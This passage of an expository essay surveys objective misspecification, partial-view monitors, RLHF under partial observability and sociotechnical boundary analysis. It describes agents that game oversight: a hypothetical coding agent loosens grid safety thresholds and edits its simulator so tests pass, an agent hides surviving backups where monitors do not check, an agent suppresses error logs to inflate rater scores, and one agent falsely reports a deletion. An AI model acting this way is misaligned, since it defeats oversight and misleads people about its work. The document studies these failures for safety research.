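Neth's other criticism is that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only one kind of imperfect objective, the *subset proxy*, which drops some attributes and keeps the rest. Designers may also use something correlated with what they care about, such as time on a site as a sign of well-being. Neth shows that Theorem 1 extends to this case. If time on the site and well-being draw on the same limited resources and the machine maximises time on the site, well-being ends at its minimum, whatever the correlation was at the start. Theorem 1 doesn't cover a third case, in which designers count all the right attributes but combine them with too simple a formula, such as an unweighted sum when the true weights differ.

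*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) takes up this last possibility. It defines a *tradeoff proxy* as an objective that rises with every attribute people care about and can differ from human values only in how it trades one attribute against another. The frontier of the feasible region consists of the states in which nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. The paper proves that, when the feasible region is bounded, maximizing some tradeoff proxy lowers utility to a given level η or below if and only if some point on the frontier has utility η or below. This holds because every tradeoff proxy peaks on the frontier, and for any frontier point there is a tradeoff proxy that peaks only there.

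In the recommender, the frontier includes (10, 0, 0, 0), which has a utility of 10. Some objective that counts all four attributes therefore does more damage than the one that ignored two of them. A simple weighting is enough to cause this. If revenue has a weight of 10 and the other three attributes have a weight of 1, the system ends at about (9.85, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99), with a utility of 12.81. If the weight on revenue is 2 instead, the utility is 18.90, which is close to the best possible.

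The size of the error in the weights therefore matters a lot, but the theorem doesn't account for how likely a large error is. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this. They show that catastrophic objectives exist, but estimating their probability would require an assumption about which objectives training tends to produce. The worst outcome, the lowest utility anywhere in the region, also requires an unusual region. It can't happen in the recommender, because every other state is better than (0, 0, 0, 0).

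In their restaurant example, an agent buys ingredients and prepares meals. It has accurate data on the number of meals and on customer satisfaction, and its objective rises with both. It may still buy the cheapest ingredients and serve as many meals as possible, even though customers hate them. As with the cleaning robot that undervalued the kitchen, nothing here is missing from the state, hidden from the monitor or outside the boundary.

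Checking that an objective agrees with human judgement in most states doesn't rule this out. In another of their examples, an agent controls two railway switches, which have four possible settings. People value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last is a crash. The agent values the first three settings as people do but values the crash at 1, so it will choose the crash.

### Workers with several tasks

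Economists studied a similar problem with employees. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute about paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics expected teachers to teach only what the tests covered and to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Paying factory workers by the piece raises the same worry, that they will neglect quality and the care of their machines.

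In their model, a worker divides effort between tasks. The employer gets a benefit B, the worker bears a personal cost C, and pay is a fixed wage plus a rate α for each unit of measured output. If the employer can measure only the first of two tasks, the best rate is:

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on each task, and the C terms with two subscripts measure how effort on one task changes the cost of further effort on the same task or the other. The fraction C₁₂/C₂₂ is the effort the worker withdraws from the second task for each extra unit spent on the first. The denominator grows with the worker's dislike of risk, r, and the noise in the measurement, σ², and equals 1 if the measurement is perfect.

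Suppose each extra unit of effort is worth 10 on tested skills and 8 on curiosity, and the test is perfect. If the two tasks don't interfere, the school should pay for test scores at a rate of 10. If each extra unit of effort on tested skills takes half a unit from curiosity, the rate should be 10 − 8 × 0.5 = 6. The rate is lower even though the test is perfect, because effort on tested skills now reduces effort on curiosity, which the school can't measure.

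Sometimes the best bonus rate is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a contractor renovating a house for an owner who can measure punctuality but not attention to detail. They assume that a job done without attention to detail is worthless, and that the contractor will happily do a certain amount of work without a bonus. At a fixed wage, the contractor doesn't mind how that work is divided between punctuality and detail, and can follow the owner's wishes. Any bonus for punctuality shifts all the effort to finishing on time, which makes the job worthless. A negative bonus shifts all the effort to detail, which also reduces the job's value. A fixed wage is therefore best, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

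This solution depends on a worker who will do some unmeasured work without extra pay. The machine in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has no aim apart from its objective, so weakening the reward would not make it attend to anything else. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, if the tasks can be separated. This recommendation applies more easily to machines.

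### Changing the objective as the state changes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose, as one remedy for a fixed objective, letting the person replace it at regular intervals or switch the machine off. Each objective should count the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, which is the utility gained by raising an attribute slightly, divided by the resulting increase in the constraint function. In the recommender, the sensitivity of an attribute with value s is 1/(2s). At (1, 1, 7, 7), it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers' original objective is the right one. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are equal and the person should switch the machine off. If the system has already reached (7, 7, 1, 1), the order is reversed and the person should switch to an objective that counts diversity and well-being.

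This works only if the machine is *efficient*, meaning that it puts whatever it frees by lowering an omitted attribute into the counted ones. Otherwise it might destroy most of the site's diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe policy would be to switch it off at once. The machine must also change things slowly relative to how often the person reviews it, and it must not obstruct the reviews. If the recommender goes from the table's first row to its last between two reviews, the person finds a utility of 14.14 at the second.

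Neth objects that working out the sensitivities requires measuring both true utility and every attribute. Designers who could do that would have little reason to use a partial objective.

Current language-model agents only partly meet these assumptions. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that companies often deploy AI systems with frozen parameters, so whatever a model learned to pursue in training stays the same until the next version. An operator can rewrite an agent's instructions between tasks, which changes part of the objective. But the remedy assumes that the person sees the full history of the state at every review, and an operator's logs omit much of it. Agents aren't always efficient either, since one that deletes the wrong file lowers one attribute without raising another.

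### Penalising effects on the rest of the state

Another remedy is to forbid the machine from changing the omitted attributes. Every gain in the objective is then a gain in utility, provided that the objective values the counted attributes as the person does. From (1, 1, 7, 7), this would stop the recommender from doing anything useful, because diversity and well-being already take up 98 of the 100 units. From (1, 1, 5, 5), it could reach (5, 5, 5, 5). If the person also keeps changing the objective so that it always pairs the most sensitive attribute with the least sensitive one, the state converges to the best possible one. Combining the remedies requires the assumptions of both, and a machine can't easily hold constant many attributes that nobody has listed.

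Impact penalties try to do without the list. *Relative reachability* penalises actions that make other states harder to reach. *Attainable utility preservation* uses a set of auxiliary goals and penalises changes in how well the agent could still achieve them. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give its penalty for taking action a in state s:

Penalty(s, a) = sum over all auxiliary goals i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)|

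Qᵢ is the most the agent could still achieve on goal i after the action, and a₀ is a baseline action such as doing nothing. The method divides the penalty by the sum of the baseline values, and the agent maximises its ordinary reward minus λ times the result. Suppose the Q values for two auxiliary goals are 10 and 5 if the recommender does nothing, and 6 and 5 if it hides all small creators. The penalty is 4, and dividing by 15 gives 0.27. If λ is 3, hiding the creators lowers the agent's reward by 0.8.

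The idea is that an action that greatly affects many different goals probably also greatly affects what people care about. But if none of the auxiliary goals depends on community well-being, the agent can ruin it without penalty. Overman and Bayati also note that someone has to calculate the best achievable result for every auxiliary goal, that the method has no principled way to choose λ, and that it offers no guarantee about how often violations will occur. Calculating the best achievable results is feasible in a small simulated world, but not for an agent with an email account and free use of a computer.

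Designers can use simpler penalties with language-model agents. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents did favours for one another, some of which (the "trap" favours) could harm a team that wasn't present. A penalty for harming that team reduced the share of trap favours that caused harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the share of favours that agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, so part of the improvement came from helping less. The experimenters knew whom to protect when they wrote the penalty, so the result is evidence that agents respond to a penalty for a named harm, but not that a general penalty would protect something nobody had thought of.

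### Limiting how hard the agent optimises

In the recommender, stopping when the objective reaches 10 gives the best possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of this, which they call *Goldilocks' Law*. They start from default behaviour chosen without any knowledge of the environment or of what people want, and penalise the agent according to how far it moves from that default. However little information about human preferences the objective is allowed to contain, some objective and degree of restraint make the agent do better on average than the default. This requires only that some default policies sometimes turn out better than others. The proof doesn't specify which degree of restraint to choose.

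They expect that, without restraint, objectives that score only outcomes will lead to catastrophe. Their example is a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software and is scored on the number of outages and on simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. An incompetent agent would be fairly harmless, because even getting a change accepted takes skill.

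Their proof shows that a safe objective must contain at least D/p bits of information, where p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, and D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. They suggest that the coding agent might need millions or billions of terabytes. This estimate depends heavily on D. If the safety threshold is 0.5 and optimising an arbitrary objective would yield about 0.01, D is roughly 2.3 bits. Even if p is one in a billion, the minimum is then about 0.3 gigabytes, which a company could easily supply, so the impossibility follows only if safe outcomes are astronomically rare.

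Marklund and colleagues note that developers often already limit a language model's optimisation by keeping it close to its pretrained version during later training, or by stopping training early. They also say that a frozen model isn't explicitly optimising an outcome-based objective when people use it, so the unrestrained maximiser in the theorems is a poor description of present agents. It is an open question whether such models still behave as if they were optimising one. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation, because a gap between the specified and the intended goal is inevitable. Cross and colleagues suggest *quantilizers*, which choose from a top fraction of the available actions, say the best tenth, instead of always taking the best one.

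Neth considers a simpler rule, under which people let the agent work until things start getting worse, then stop it and look for a better objective. They need a reliable way to tell whether life is improving overall, but they don't have to measure each attribute. The agent must also allow them to switch it off. However, harm may show up late or have a cause other than the agent, and a monitor that covers only part of the state may miss when utility begins to fall.

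## Mathematical models of monitors that see part of the state

Listing every fact that matters is little help if the monitor can't see some of them. Suppose Tom asks a ticket shop to erase his account, and the shop gives the job to an agent. The shop's definition of the state covers everything Tom cares about, including whether a copy remains in a backup. But the shop's monitor checks only the customer database, so it reports "gone" whether or not a backup copy remains.

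No cleverer analysis of that reading would help. The proof takes two lines:

- Suppose that states s and t produce the same observation, and that s satisfies the value and t doesn't.
- A monitor based on that observation gives the same verdict in both states, so it misjudges one of them.

Answering at random doesn't avoid this problem. If the monitor answers "satisfied" with probability q, it is wrong with probability 1 − q in s and q in t, so its two error probabilities always add up to 1. If it gives a numerical score, that score must differ from one of the two true scores by at least half the gap between them. The monitor can avoid a wrong verdict only by giving none, as the kitchen monitor did when it reported "cupboards unknown".

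### What a reading of "gone" is worth

The monitor's error rate depends on how common the two states are. In a hypothetical example, the agent handles 1,000 requests, erasing every copy in 600 cases and leaving a backup in 400, and the check returns "gone" every time. A "gone" result therefore means that every copy was deleted with probability 0.6, the same probability the shop would have assigned without checking. An agent's own report can be just as uninformative. In Shapira and colleagues' study, one agent reported deleting an email that still existed.

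The shop then adds a search of the backups, which finds 90% of surviving copies and never raises a false alarm. It finds 360 of the 400 copies. The other 640 requests come back clean, and 600 of those are true deletions:

P(deleted, given a clean result) = 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.94

Whether a second search would help depends on why the first one missed 40 copies. If the misses were random, the second would find 36 of them, and the probability of deletion given a clean result would be 0.993. If instead the copies are spread evenly over ten storage sites and the search covers only nine, a second search would miss the same 40.

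The 0.94 would also be wrong if the agent learned which copies the shop checks, because that figure depends on how often the agent leaves copies and where it leaves them, and the agent can change both. An agent rewarded for clean results could leave every surviving copy at the tenth site. All 1,000 requests would then come back clean, and the probability that a clean result meant true deletion would fall back to 0.6. It could fall further, because an agent that never gets caught has less reason to delete anything. If true deletions dropped to 20%, the probability would be 0.2, but the shop would still report 0.94.

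In their 2016 paper on open systems, Alechina and colleagues separately analyse an inadvertent setting, where an agent gains nothing by violating a norm, and a strategic setting, where it gains something and chooses whether to try. The 0.94 figure applies to the inadvertent setting. To make it more robust, the shop could pick nine of the ten sites at random after the agent has finished, so that a copy has a 90% chance of being found wherever it is. The shop could also estimate how many copies survive by dividing the number it finds by 0.9, and would notice if the agent deleted less often. However, it would need access to all ten sites.

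### Recovering hidden facts from a series of readings

A series of readings can resolve an ambiguity that a single reading leaves. For Ashby's pendulum, one reading of 10 degrees doesn't determine the angular velocity, but two successive readings do, so the velocity doesn't have to be measured separately. With the usual approximation for small swings, the next reading can be predicted by multiplying the latest one by about 0.65 and subtracting the one before it. Readings of 30 and then 10 degrees would be followed by one of about −24 degrees.

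Kalman's *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960) calls a system *completely observable* if measurements over a finite time determine all of its state variables, and works out when linear systems meet this condition. (Software engineers use "observability" more loosely, for the logs and traces they collect.) In a linear system, each reading is a weighted sum of the state variables. With n unknown variables, each reading supplies one equation, and n independent equations are enough to solve for all of them. If the first n equations aren't independent, later readings add no new information.

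The timing of the readings matters too. A 40 cm pendulum takes about 0.63 seconds to swing from one side to the other. If somebody reads its angle at exactly that interval, the readings are 10, −10, 10, −10, whatever the velocity was at the first reading. Kalman derives the sampling periods that cause the equivalent problem in controlling a system, and his *principle of duality* extends the result to observing one.

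Working out the state from the readings requires a known model of the system. The factor of 0.65, for example, depends on the pendulum's length and the time between readings. Kalman's scheme for estimating the state uses an exact copy of the system's dynamics to predict the next reading, then compares the prediction with the actual reading and corrects the estimate. In this part of the theory, Kalman also assumes that nothing outside the system acts on it. If somebody taps the pendulum between readings, the same two angles can correspond to a different velocity.

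An agent is more like the person tapping the pendulum, so the shop would need a model of what the agent does between checks and of the people and services that react to it. Even a perfect model wouldn't reveal a backup that never affects the customer database. The shop could repeat its local check daily for a year and read "gone" every time. The backup becomes observable only if it affects a later reading, for example when somebody restores the database from it and Tom's account reappears.

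Active testing has a similar limit. *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) considers an experimenter who applies inputs to a system at rest and records the outputs. The experiment identifies only the part of the system that the inputs can affect and the outputs can reveal. If the system's dynamics change over time, a stable system and an unstable one can give exactly the same results, so the experimenter could not tell which one they had tested.

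### Norms that an imperfect monitor can enforce

Researchers on multi-agent systems study the same problem for norms. A 2018 survey by Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith distinguishes monitors that make errors from monitors that report correctly but see only part of the state. The shop's database check is the second kind, because it is always right about the database but covers nothing else.

*Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) treats a monitor as a fixed set of yes-or-no questions about the state. Two states are indistinguishable if every question has the same answer in both, and two paths are indistinguishable if their states are indistinguishable at every step. A monitor with k questions can distinguish at most 2ᵏ kinds of state.

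In one example, cars drive at 60, 70 or 80 mph on a road with a limit of 60, and a camera detects only whether a car is going faster than 70. The monitor reports a violation if every path consistent with the camera's readings breaks the norm, and compliance if every such path keeps it. Otherwise, the result is "undefined". The monitor reports a violation for a car at 80, but the camera can't distinguish 60 from 70, so the result for both is undefined. The monitor can therefore detect some violations but never confirm compliance. The same camera would make a perfect monitor if the limit were 70, so whether a monitor is perfect depends on the norm as well as the equipment.

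Adding questions can only shrink the set of undefined cases, but it may be expensive or impossible. Alechina and colleagues also describe earlier work by Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout (2013) on combining several monitors into an ideal one. For example, a camera that detects speeds above 60 and another that detects speeds above 70 can together identify all three speeds. If none of the monitors can distinguish two paths, combining them doesn't help.

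Criado and Such keep both the norm and the monitor, and reconstruct unobserved actions from the observed ones. This detected more violations in their simulations, but some of the good results are weaker evidence than they seem. When agents in the small scenarios had 128 possible actions, every monitor performed well because the conditions for each action became so complex that agents mostly did nothing.

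Alechina and colleagues change the norm instead. They replace it with the closest one that the existing monitor can check perfectly, which counts something as a violation only if the monitor's answers prove that it broke the original norm. On the road, the replacement is "don't drive faster than 70". Anyone who breaks it has also broken the limit of 60, so the authority never fines an innocent driver. They prove that any other replacement with this guarantee misses at least as many violations. (Their worked example contains a slip. The closest version of an obligation to drive at 60 should be "drive at 60 or 70", but they give the formula for speeds above 70.)

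This approach does not fine drivers going 70. Some of them may have driven at 60 when they thought the old limit applied. The paper points out that agents need to know which norms are in force to decide rationally whether to comply, and the same information lets them work out how fast they can drive without a fine.

For Tom's account, the closest norm that the database check can monitor is "leave no record in the customer database". The agent complies with it in all 1,000 cases, including the 400 where a backup survives. The 100% compliance rate is correct for this norm, but would mislead Tom if the shop published it under the heading "deletion requests".

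A monitor can also miss violations because it checks a minimum standard instead of the quality that people want. Alechina and colleagues mention a university that requires lecturers to return feedback by a deadline. A program can't easily check whether the feedback is good, but it can check that each message contains a grade and a minimum amount of text. This check detects a message without a grade, but not a lecturer who pastes the same two paragraphs into every message along with a grade.

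There can be several ways to weaken a norm. A road authority could buy a few accurate cameras and in effect enforce the speed limit only near them, or buy many crude ones and enforce a higher limit along more of the road. Which option is closer to the original norm depends on which violations matter most.

The guarantee against unfair punishment makes sense for fines. Where an undetected violation could do serious harm, people might prefer to risk false alarms and investigate every possible violation. That would mean every car with the camera above and all 1,000 deletions with the database check, so they would need a better monitor anyway.

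### Training on feedback from people who see part of the state

The monitors described so far only evaluate an agent. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a widely used way of training language models, people's judgements also shape what the agent does. People compare pairs of results, a program learns a score that predicts their choices, and developers train the agent to raise that score. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens if the agent sees the whole state but the people see only part of it, such as a log.

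In their model, the rater forms a belief about what probably happened and judges the result by its average value under that belief. Training therefore rewards how good the agent's work looks, J_obs, instead of how good it is, J. The difference comes from two errors. E⁺ is the average amount by which the rater overestimates the work, and E⁻ is the average amount by which the rater underestimates it:

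J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

Both terms compare the agent's behaviour with the truly best behaviour. In *deceptive inflation*, the agent's behaviour looks better and the rater overestimates it more. In *overjustification*, the rater underestimates the agent's behaviour less, but the behaviour is actually worse. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

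Their main theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation, but it assumes nothing about the agent's intentions. If the truly best behaviour doesn't get the highest score, and training finds a behaviour that does, that behaviour must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This is because its J_obs is higher and its J is lower than those of the truly best behaviour, so by the equation its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. That requires a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻ or both.

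For deceptive inflation, Lang and colleagues use an agent that installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. If the installation then fails, the log looks the same as if the agent had stopped after the drivers. Suppose that half of all attempts succeed, and that the rater sees such a log and thinks a hidden failure is 50% likely. With a small penalty for hiding a failure, the values are:

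| Behaviour | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Try to install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try to install CUDA and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 |

Training therefore leads the agent to hide errors. With these numbers, it would log them if the rater's suspicion were above 5/6. But suspicion can also cause overjustification, where the agent chooses a worse action just to show that it isn't hiding anything. If only one attempt in ten succeeds, the agent should stop after the drivers, which is worth 1. A rater who is 90% suspicious values stopping at −4.4, so the agent learns to attempt the installation, which is worth −2.5.

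In their other example, an agent installs Python and then NumPy, a package for numerical work. A successful installation leaves no message unless the agent asks for a long log, which the user dislikes. Suppose that half of the attempts succeed. Compared with skipping NumPy, a quiet success is worth 5, a success with a long log is worth 4, and a failure is worth −1. The rater's trust is the probability they give to a quiet success when the log doesn't mention NumPy:

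| Behaviour | True value | Value to the rater at 10% trust | Value to the rater at 90% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install quietly | 2.0 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install with a long log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Skip NumPy | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

At 10% trust, the agent produces the long log, which is overjustification. At 90%, it skips the installation and lets the rater assume the installation succeeded. No level of trust leads to the best behaviour, a quiet installation, because skipping it leaves the same log as a quiet success and never risks an error message.

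Lang and colleagues note that the problem would disappear if the rater reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaves, a case they call unrealistic. Such a rater would know how often the agent hides errors and would judge it correctly on average, even without seeing anything. In practice, the rater's beliefs can become outdated as training changes the agent, just as the shop's 0.94 did.

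### Modelling what the rater believed

Developers who knew what raters believed could interpret the feedback correctly, but Lang and colleagues show that the feedback may still leave some values undetermined. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent added the command that hides errors. The ratings therefore reveal only the average value of these two outcomes, weighted by the rater's beliefs. They are compatible with a score that gives an enormous reward for succeeding with errors hidden, and an agent trained on that score would hide errors. In the NumPy example, by contrast, the ratings determine all the values that matter.

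They tested this with simulated raters in four settings. Ordinary training didn't find the best behaviour in any of them, while training that accounted for the rater's limited view found it in three. In one of those three, the ratings didn't fully determine the values, and they attribute the success to luck. The method needs a precise model of what each rater believes about everything that might have happened. Where the ratings do determine the values, small errors in this model cause only small errors in the result. But people don't form beliefs about every detail of a complex system, so even an approximate model is hard to build.

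A follow-up paper, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025), assumes that people think in terms of a few features. It discusses an earlier experiment in which raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball, and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If developers know that a rater believed the hand had grasped the ball, they can treat the approval as evidence that grasping is good, and not reward the hand for being in front of the ball.

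The model calculates a rating by multiplying each feature's value by how strongly the rater believes the feature is present, then adding the results. Suppose Tom cares about two features, deletion from the customer database and deletion from the backups. If he always believes that either both happened or neither did, his ratings reveal only their combined value, say 5. If he also gives a 1 to a case where he knows that the data was deleted from the database but not from the backups, the developers can work out that deletion from the backups is worth 4. In general, the ratings determine all the values if the rater's beliefs vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur.

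Nobody has a full list of the features people use, so Lang and Forré allow a broader model, which only needs to be able to represent the rater's real features and beliefs. They suggest building one from a large AI model's internal representations. Their paper is theoretical, and they leave this for later experiments.

Even then, knowing that Tom values the deletion of his backup at 4 doesn't show whether the agent deleted it. To apply his values, the developers need a record of what the agent did. If the backup is on another company's server, the shop may have no right to check.

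## Sociotechnical analysis of who decides where the system ends

Someone has to decide whether another company's server belongs to the system before anyone asks whether a shop may inspect a backup on it. In the mathematical models, this decision has already been made. Sociotechnical analysis studies how people make it and who gets to make it. A *sociotechnical system* consists of people and the equipment they work with, and researchers study the two together because a change in one affects the other.

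### Fourteen groups at one coal face

Sociotechnical analysis comes from research on British coal mining. Before mechanisation, small groups of miners handled the whole cycle of getting coal and largely managed themselves. Under the longwall method, teams of 40 to 50 men worked a much longer coal face in three shifts. Each man had one task, and nobody could see the whole operation. In 1951, Eric Trist of the Tavistock Institute in London and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, published a study of how the change affected the men. Engineers had designed the machinery and assumed the organisation of the work would follow from it.

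On a new seam at his old colliery, Bamforth had also found miners who organised themselves differently, in groups that swapped jobs and shifts and needed little supervision. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalls that the divisional coal board stopped the research there and objected to any mention of it in the 1951 paper. The board was trying to tighten management's control of the mines and feared what would happen if groups gained more autonomy. It therefore had a say in what was made public about its own mines.

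Trist, Higgin and colleagues, in *Alternative Work Organizations*, later compared two faces that used the same cutting technology in the same seam. The conventional face had 38 men in 14 groups, each paid separately for its own task. The 41 men on the other face had formed a single group, rotated between tasks and shared their pay equally.

On the conventional face, the men who cut the coal were paid by the yard, so they didn't mind leaving some for the next shift to dig out. The men who shovelled it were paid by the ton and didn't worry much about how they placed the roof supports, which the next shift had to work around. Nobody objected, because the extra work was paid too. About 32% of the time at this face went on work outside the normal production cycle, including 25 percentage points on work that one group had made for another. On the shared-pay face, work outside the cycle took up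 no more than 0.5% of the time.

For the cutters, the coal they left behind was an outside effect. For the pit's manager, the same coal was well inside the system.

Even the productivity figures depend on where one draws the system's boundary. The study puts the shared-pay face at 95% of its estimated potential and the conventional face at 67%. But the conventional face also had worse haulage, the system that carries the coal away. A second figure for that face, 78%, seems to allow for the haulage, comparing the 3.5 tons it produced per man-shift with an expected 4.5. Whether that allowance is fair depends on whether the comparison includes the haulage. Trist and colleagues thought the haulage partly belonged in it, because managers had hurt its maintenance by repeatedly sending haulage workers to help at faces that were behind schedule.

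This comparison covered one face of each kind, and men who choose to form a single group may be unusually cooperative to begin with. That might explain some of the difference in absence, which was 8.2% of shifts on the shared-pay face and 20.0% on the other. It explains the made work less well, because the shared pay removed the reason to tolerate it.

### Open systems and a canning factory

Trist described a work organisation as an *open system*, a term from the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy. A living thing survives and keeps itself in a steady state by taking in material from its surroundings, transforming it and releasing something else. A mine does the same with timber, labour and coal. An open system is different from an open setting such as the hostel kitchen, since a mine with one owner and a guarded gate is a closed setting but still an open system.

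*The Causal Texture of Organizational Environments* (Emery and Trist, 1965) argues that studying an organisation should include how events in its surroundings affect one another, as well as what passes between the organisation and those surroundings. The connections between outside events can matter more than anything the organisation does.

Their example is a British company that had about 65% of the market for a canned vegetable. It spent several million pounds on an automated factory that could only make long runs of that product. During construction, the government lifted the last postwar controls on steel strip and tin, so cans became cheap and small firms started canning imported fruit. To have something to can in winter, these firms cheaply bought American vegetables that had been grown for quick-freezing but weren't good enough to freeze. They sold the cans to supermarkets, which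 wanted products under their own names. Within three years, retailers' own brands went from less than 1% of the market to more than 50%.

The factory could have met every target for output, waste and safety throughout. By Ashby's test, the company's list of variables was too short, because the same recorded state led to different outcomes. But the company had no obvious reason to include American frozen food when it chose the list.

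Emery and Trist called surroundings that change in this way a *turbulent field*. Emery (1980) later wrote in *This Week's Citation Classic* that the label had caught the eye, "if not much more". In simpler surroundings, opportunities and dangers stay roughly where they are, or an organisation mainly has to anticipate competitors like itself. In a turbulent field, the effects of an action can grow with distance, and no organisation can adapt through its own actions alone.

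Emery and Trist thought that shared values could help because people who can't trace the consequences of their actions can still follow a common rule, such as one of the Ten Commandments. This fits awkwardly with scoring values on states. If people rely on values most when they can't trace the consequences, a monitor often won't be able to trace them either. Shared values also take time to form, which Emery and Trist estimated at no less than a generation for a whole society.

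### Boundary critique

Emery and Trist wrote mainly for people who run organisations. *Boundary critique* also gives a role to people the organisation has left out. It began with the American philosopher C. West Churchman, who held that systems thinking starts "when first you see the world through the eyes of another". In the 1980s, Werner Ulrich developed it into a method called critical systems heuristics.

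A *boundary judgement* is a decision about what to treat as relevant. Ulrich, in *A Brief Introduction to Critical Systems Heuristics (CSH)*, argues that such judgements select facts and values together. If a city planning an airport counts only the people inside its limits, it leaves out both the fact of noise in the next town and the value of quiet nights there. Conversely, a planner who starts to care about sleep will want noise readings from further away, which may show that the boundary was too narrow.

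In a 1992 paper, the systems theorist Gerald Midgley argued that when two groups draw different boundaries, the people and issues between the narrower boundary and the wider one become marginal. The groups often end up treating them as sacred (deserving special protection) or profane (deserving no attention).

### Twelve questions about a refund agent

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to negotiate refunds. Priya buys an £80 kettle that arrives with a cracked lid. The shop's published terms promise a full refund for damaged goods, but the agent's instructions are to close cases quickly and cheaply and keep customers happy. The agent offers her £10, then £20, then £30. After 40 minutes, Priya accepts the £30, keeps the kettle and rates the chat four out of five.

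Ulrich and Reynolds (2020), in *Critical Systems Heuristics*, set out twelve boundary questions, which cover motivation, control, knowledge and legitimacy. Each question has two versions, one about how things are and one about how they ought to be. The shop's design answers the "is" version, and Priya might answer the "ought" version quite differently:

| Question, in short | The shop's design | What Priya might want |
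|---|---|---|
| Who benefits? | The shop | The shop and anyone with a valid claim |
| What is the purpose? | Settling claims cheaply | Paying what the terms promise |
| What measures success? | Money saved, cases closed, ratings | Share of valid claims paid in full |
| Who is in control? | The head of customer service | The same person, but open to appeal |
| What do they control? | The agent's instructions and spending limit | Also how easily a customer can reach a human |
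| What is beyond their control? | The payment firm's rules | Also the shop's published terms |
| Who provides knowledge? | The software supplier | Also the staff who inspect returns |
| What knowledge counts? | Which offers people accept | What condition the goods arrived in |
| What counts as assurance of success? | A closed case | A check of closed cases against the terms |
| Who speaks for people affected but not involved? | Nobody | A consumer group |
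| How can those people object? | They can't | A complaints channel open to anyone |
| What happens when views conflict? | The shop's view prevails | An ombudsman decides |

The question of what the decision maker can't control is easy to overlook. If the head of customer service can't change the published terms, the agent shouldn't bargain over them, but if the terms are just another resource, the agent can treat a promise of £80 as an opening offer.

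The answers also determine which facts go into the state. Four parties could each keep an accurate record and end up with these:

| Party | Facts in its record | What the record suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | £30 refund, case closed in 40 minutes, rating of four | A good settlement that saved £50 |
| Priya | Photo of the lid, the published terms, 40 minutes lost, £30 refunded instead of £80 | A broken promise that she agreed to |
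| Payment firm | £80 charge, £30 refund, no dispute | An ordinary partial refund |
| Other customers | What each of them got for similar damage, and how hard each had to push | Unequal treatment, if anyone compares |

The £30 appears in the first three records. The other customers wouldn't know about it, and they don't really share a record. One of them, Ben, might have got the full £80 for the same crack by threatening to dispute the charge, but he and Priya will never meet. The shop could compare their cases from its own logs, but it has no reason to while it measures each case separately.

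An online institution could avoid some of this by keeping one record that everyone accepts, but it would have to control the payment firm's ledger and know what happened to the kettle in transit.

How we classify the failure also depends on whose record we start from. The published terms are an omitted variable in the shop's state. The payment firm can't see the cracked lid, though it might well consider it relevant if Priya disputed the charge. Ben's refund is outside the boundary of Priya's case. If the shop redefined the system as all refunds for damaged kettles, Ben's refund would be inside the boundary, even though nothing had happened to Ben.

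The other customers are marginal in Midgley's sense, because a consumer group would include them and the shop wouldn't. The shop might describe people who claim often as abusers of the system, the consumer group might describe all of them as victims, and both could do so without looking at their claims.

### Abstraction errors

Software designers have to leave things out to build anything. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes five ways this goes wrong in research on fair machine learning. One of them, the *framing trap*, is failing to model the whole system in which fairness is supposed to hold. For the refund agent, this could mean testing whether its offers are fair but ignoring that only persistent customers get past the first offer.

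The other four traps can be just as serious. A shop might use an agent that works well for kettles on medical equipment (the portability trap). It might reduce fairness to a formula, although people argue about fairness case by case (the formalism trap). It might not notice that customers have learned to threaten disputes because the agent rewards threats (the ripple effect trap). Or it might never consider paying every claim under £100 without an agent (the solutionism trap).

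*Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems* (Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung, 2020) gives a child welfare example of the first problem. A team built a tool that flagged high-risk cases more accurately than the existing process. But caseworkers overrode it more often than was justified, for reasons still under investigation. The tool's accuracy was therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of the decisions about children.

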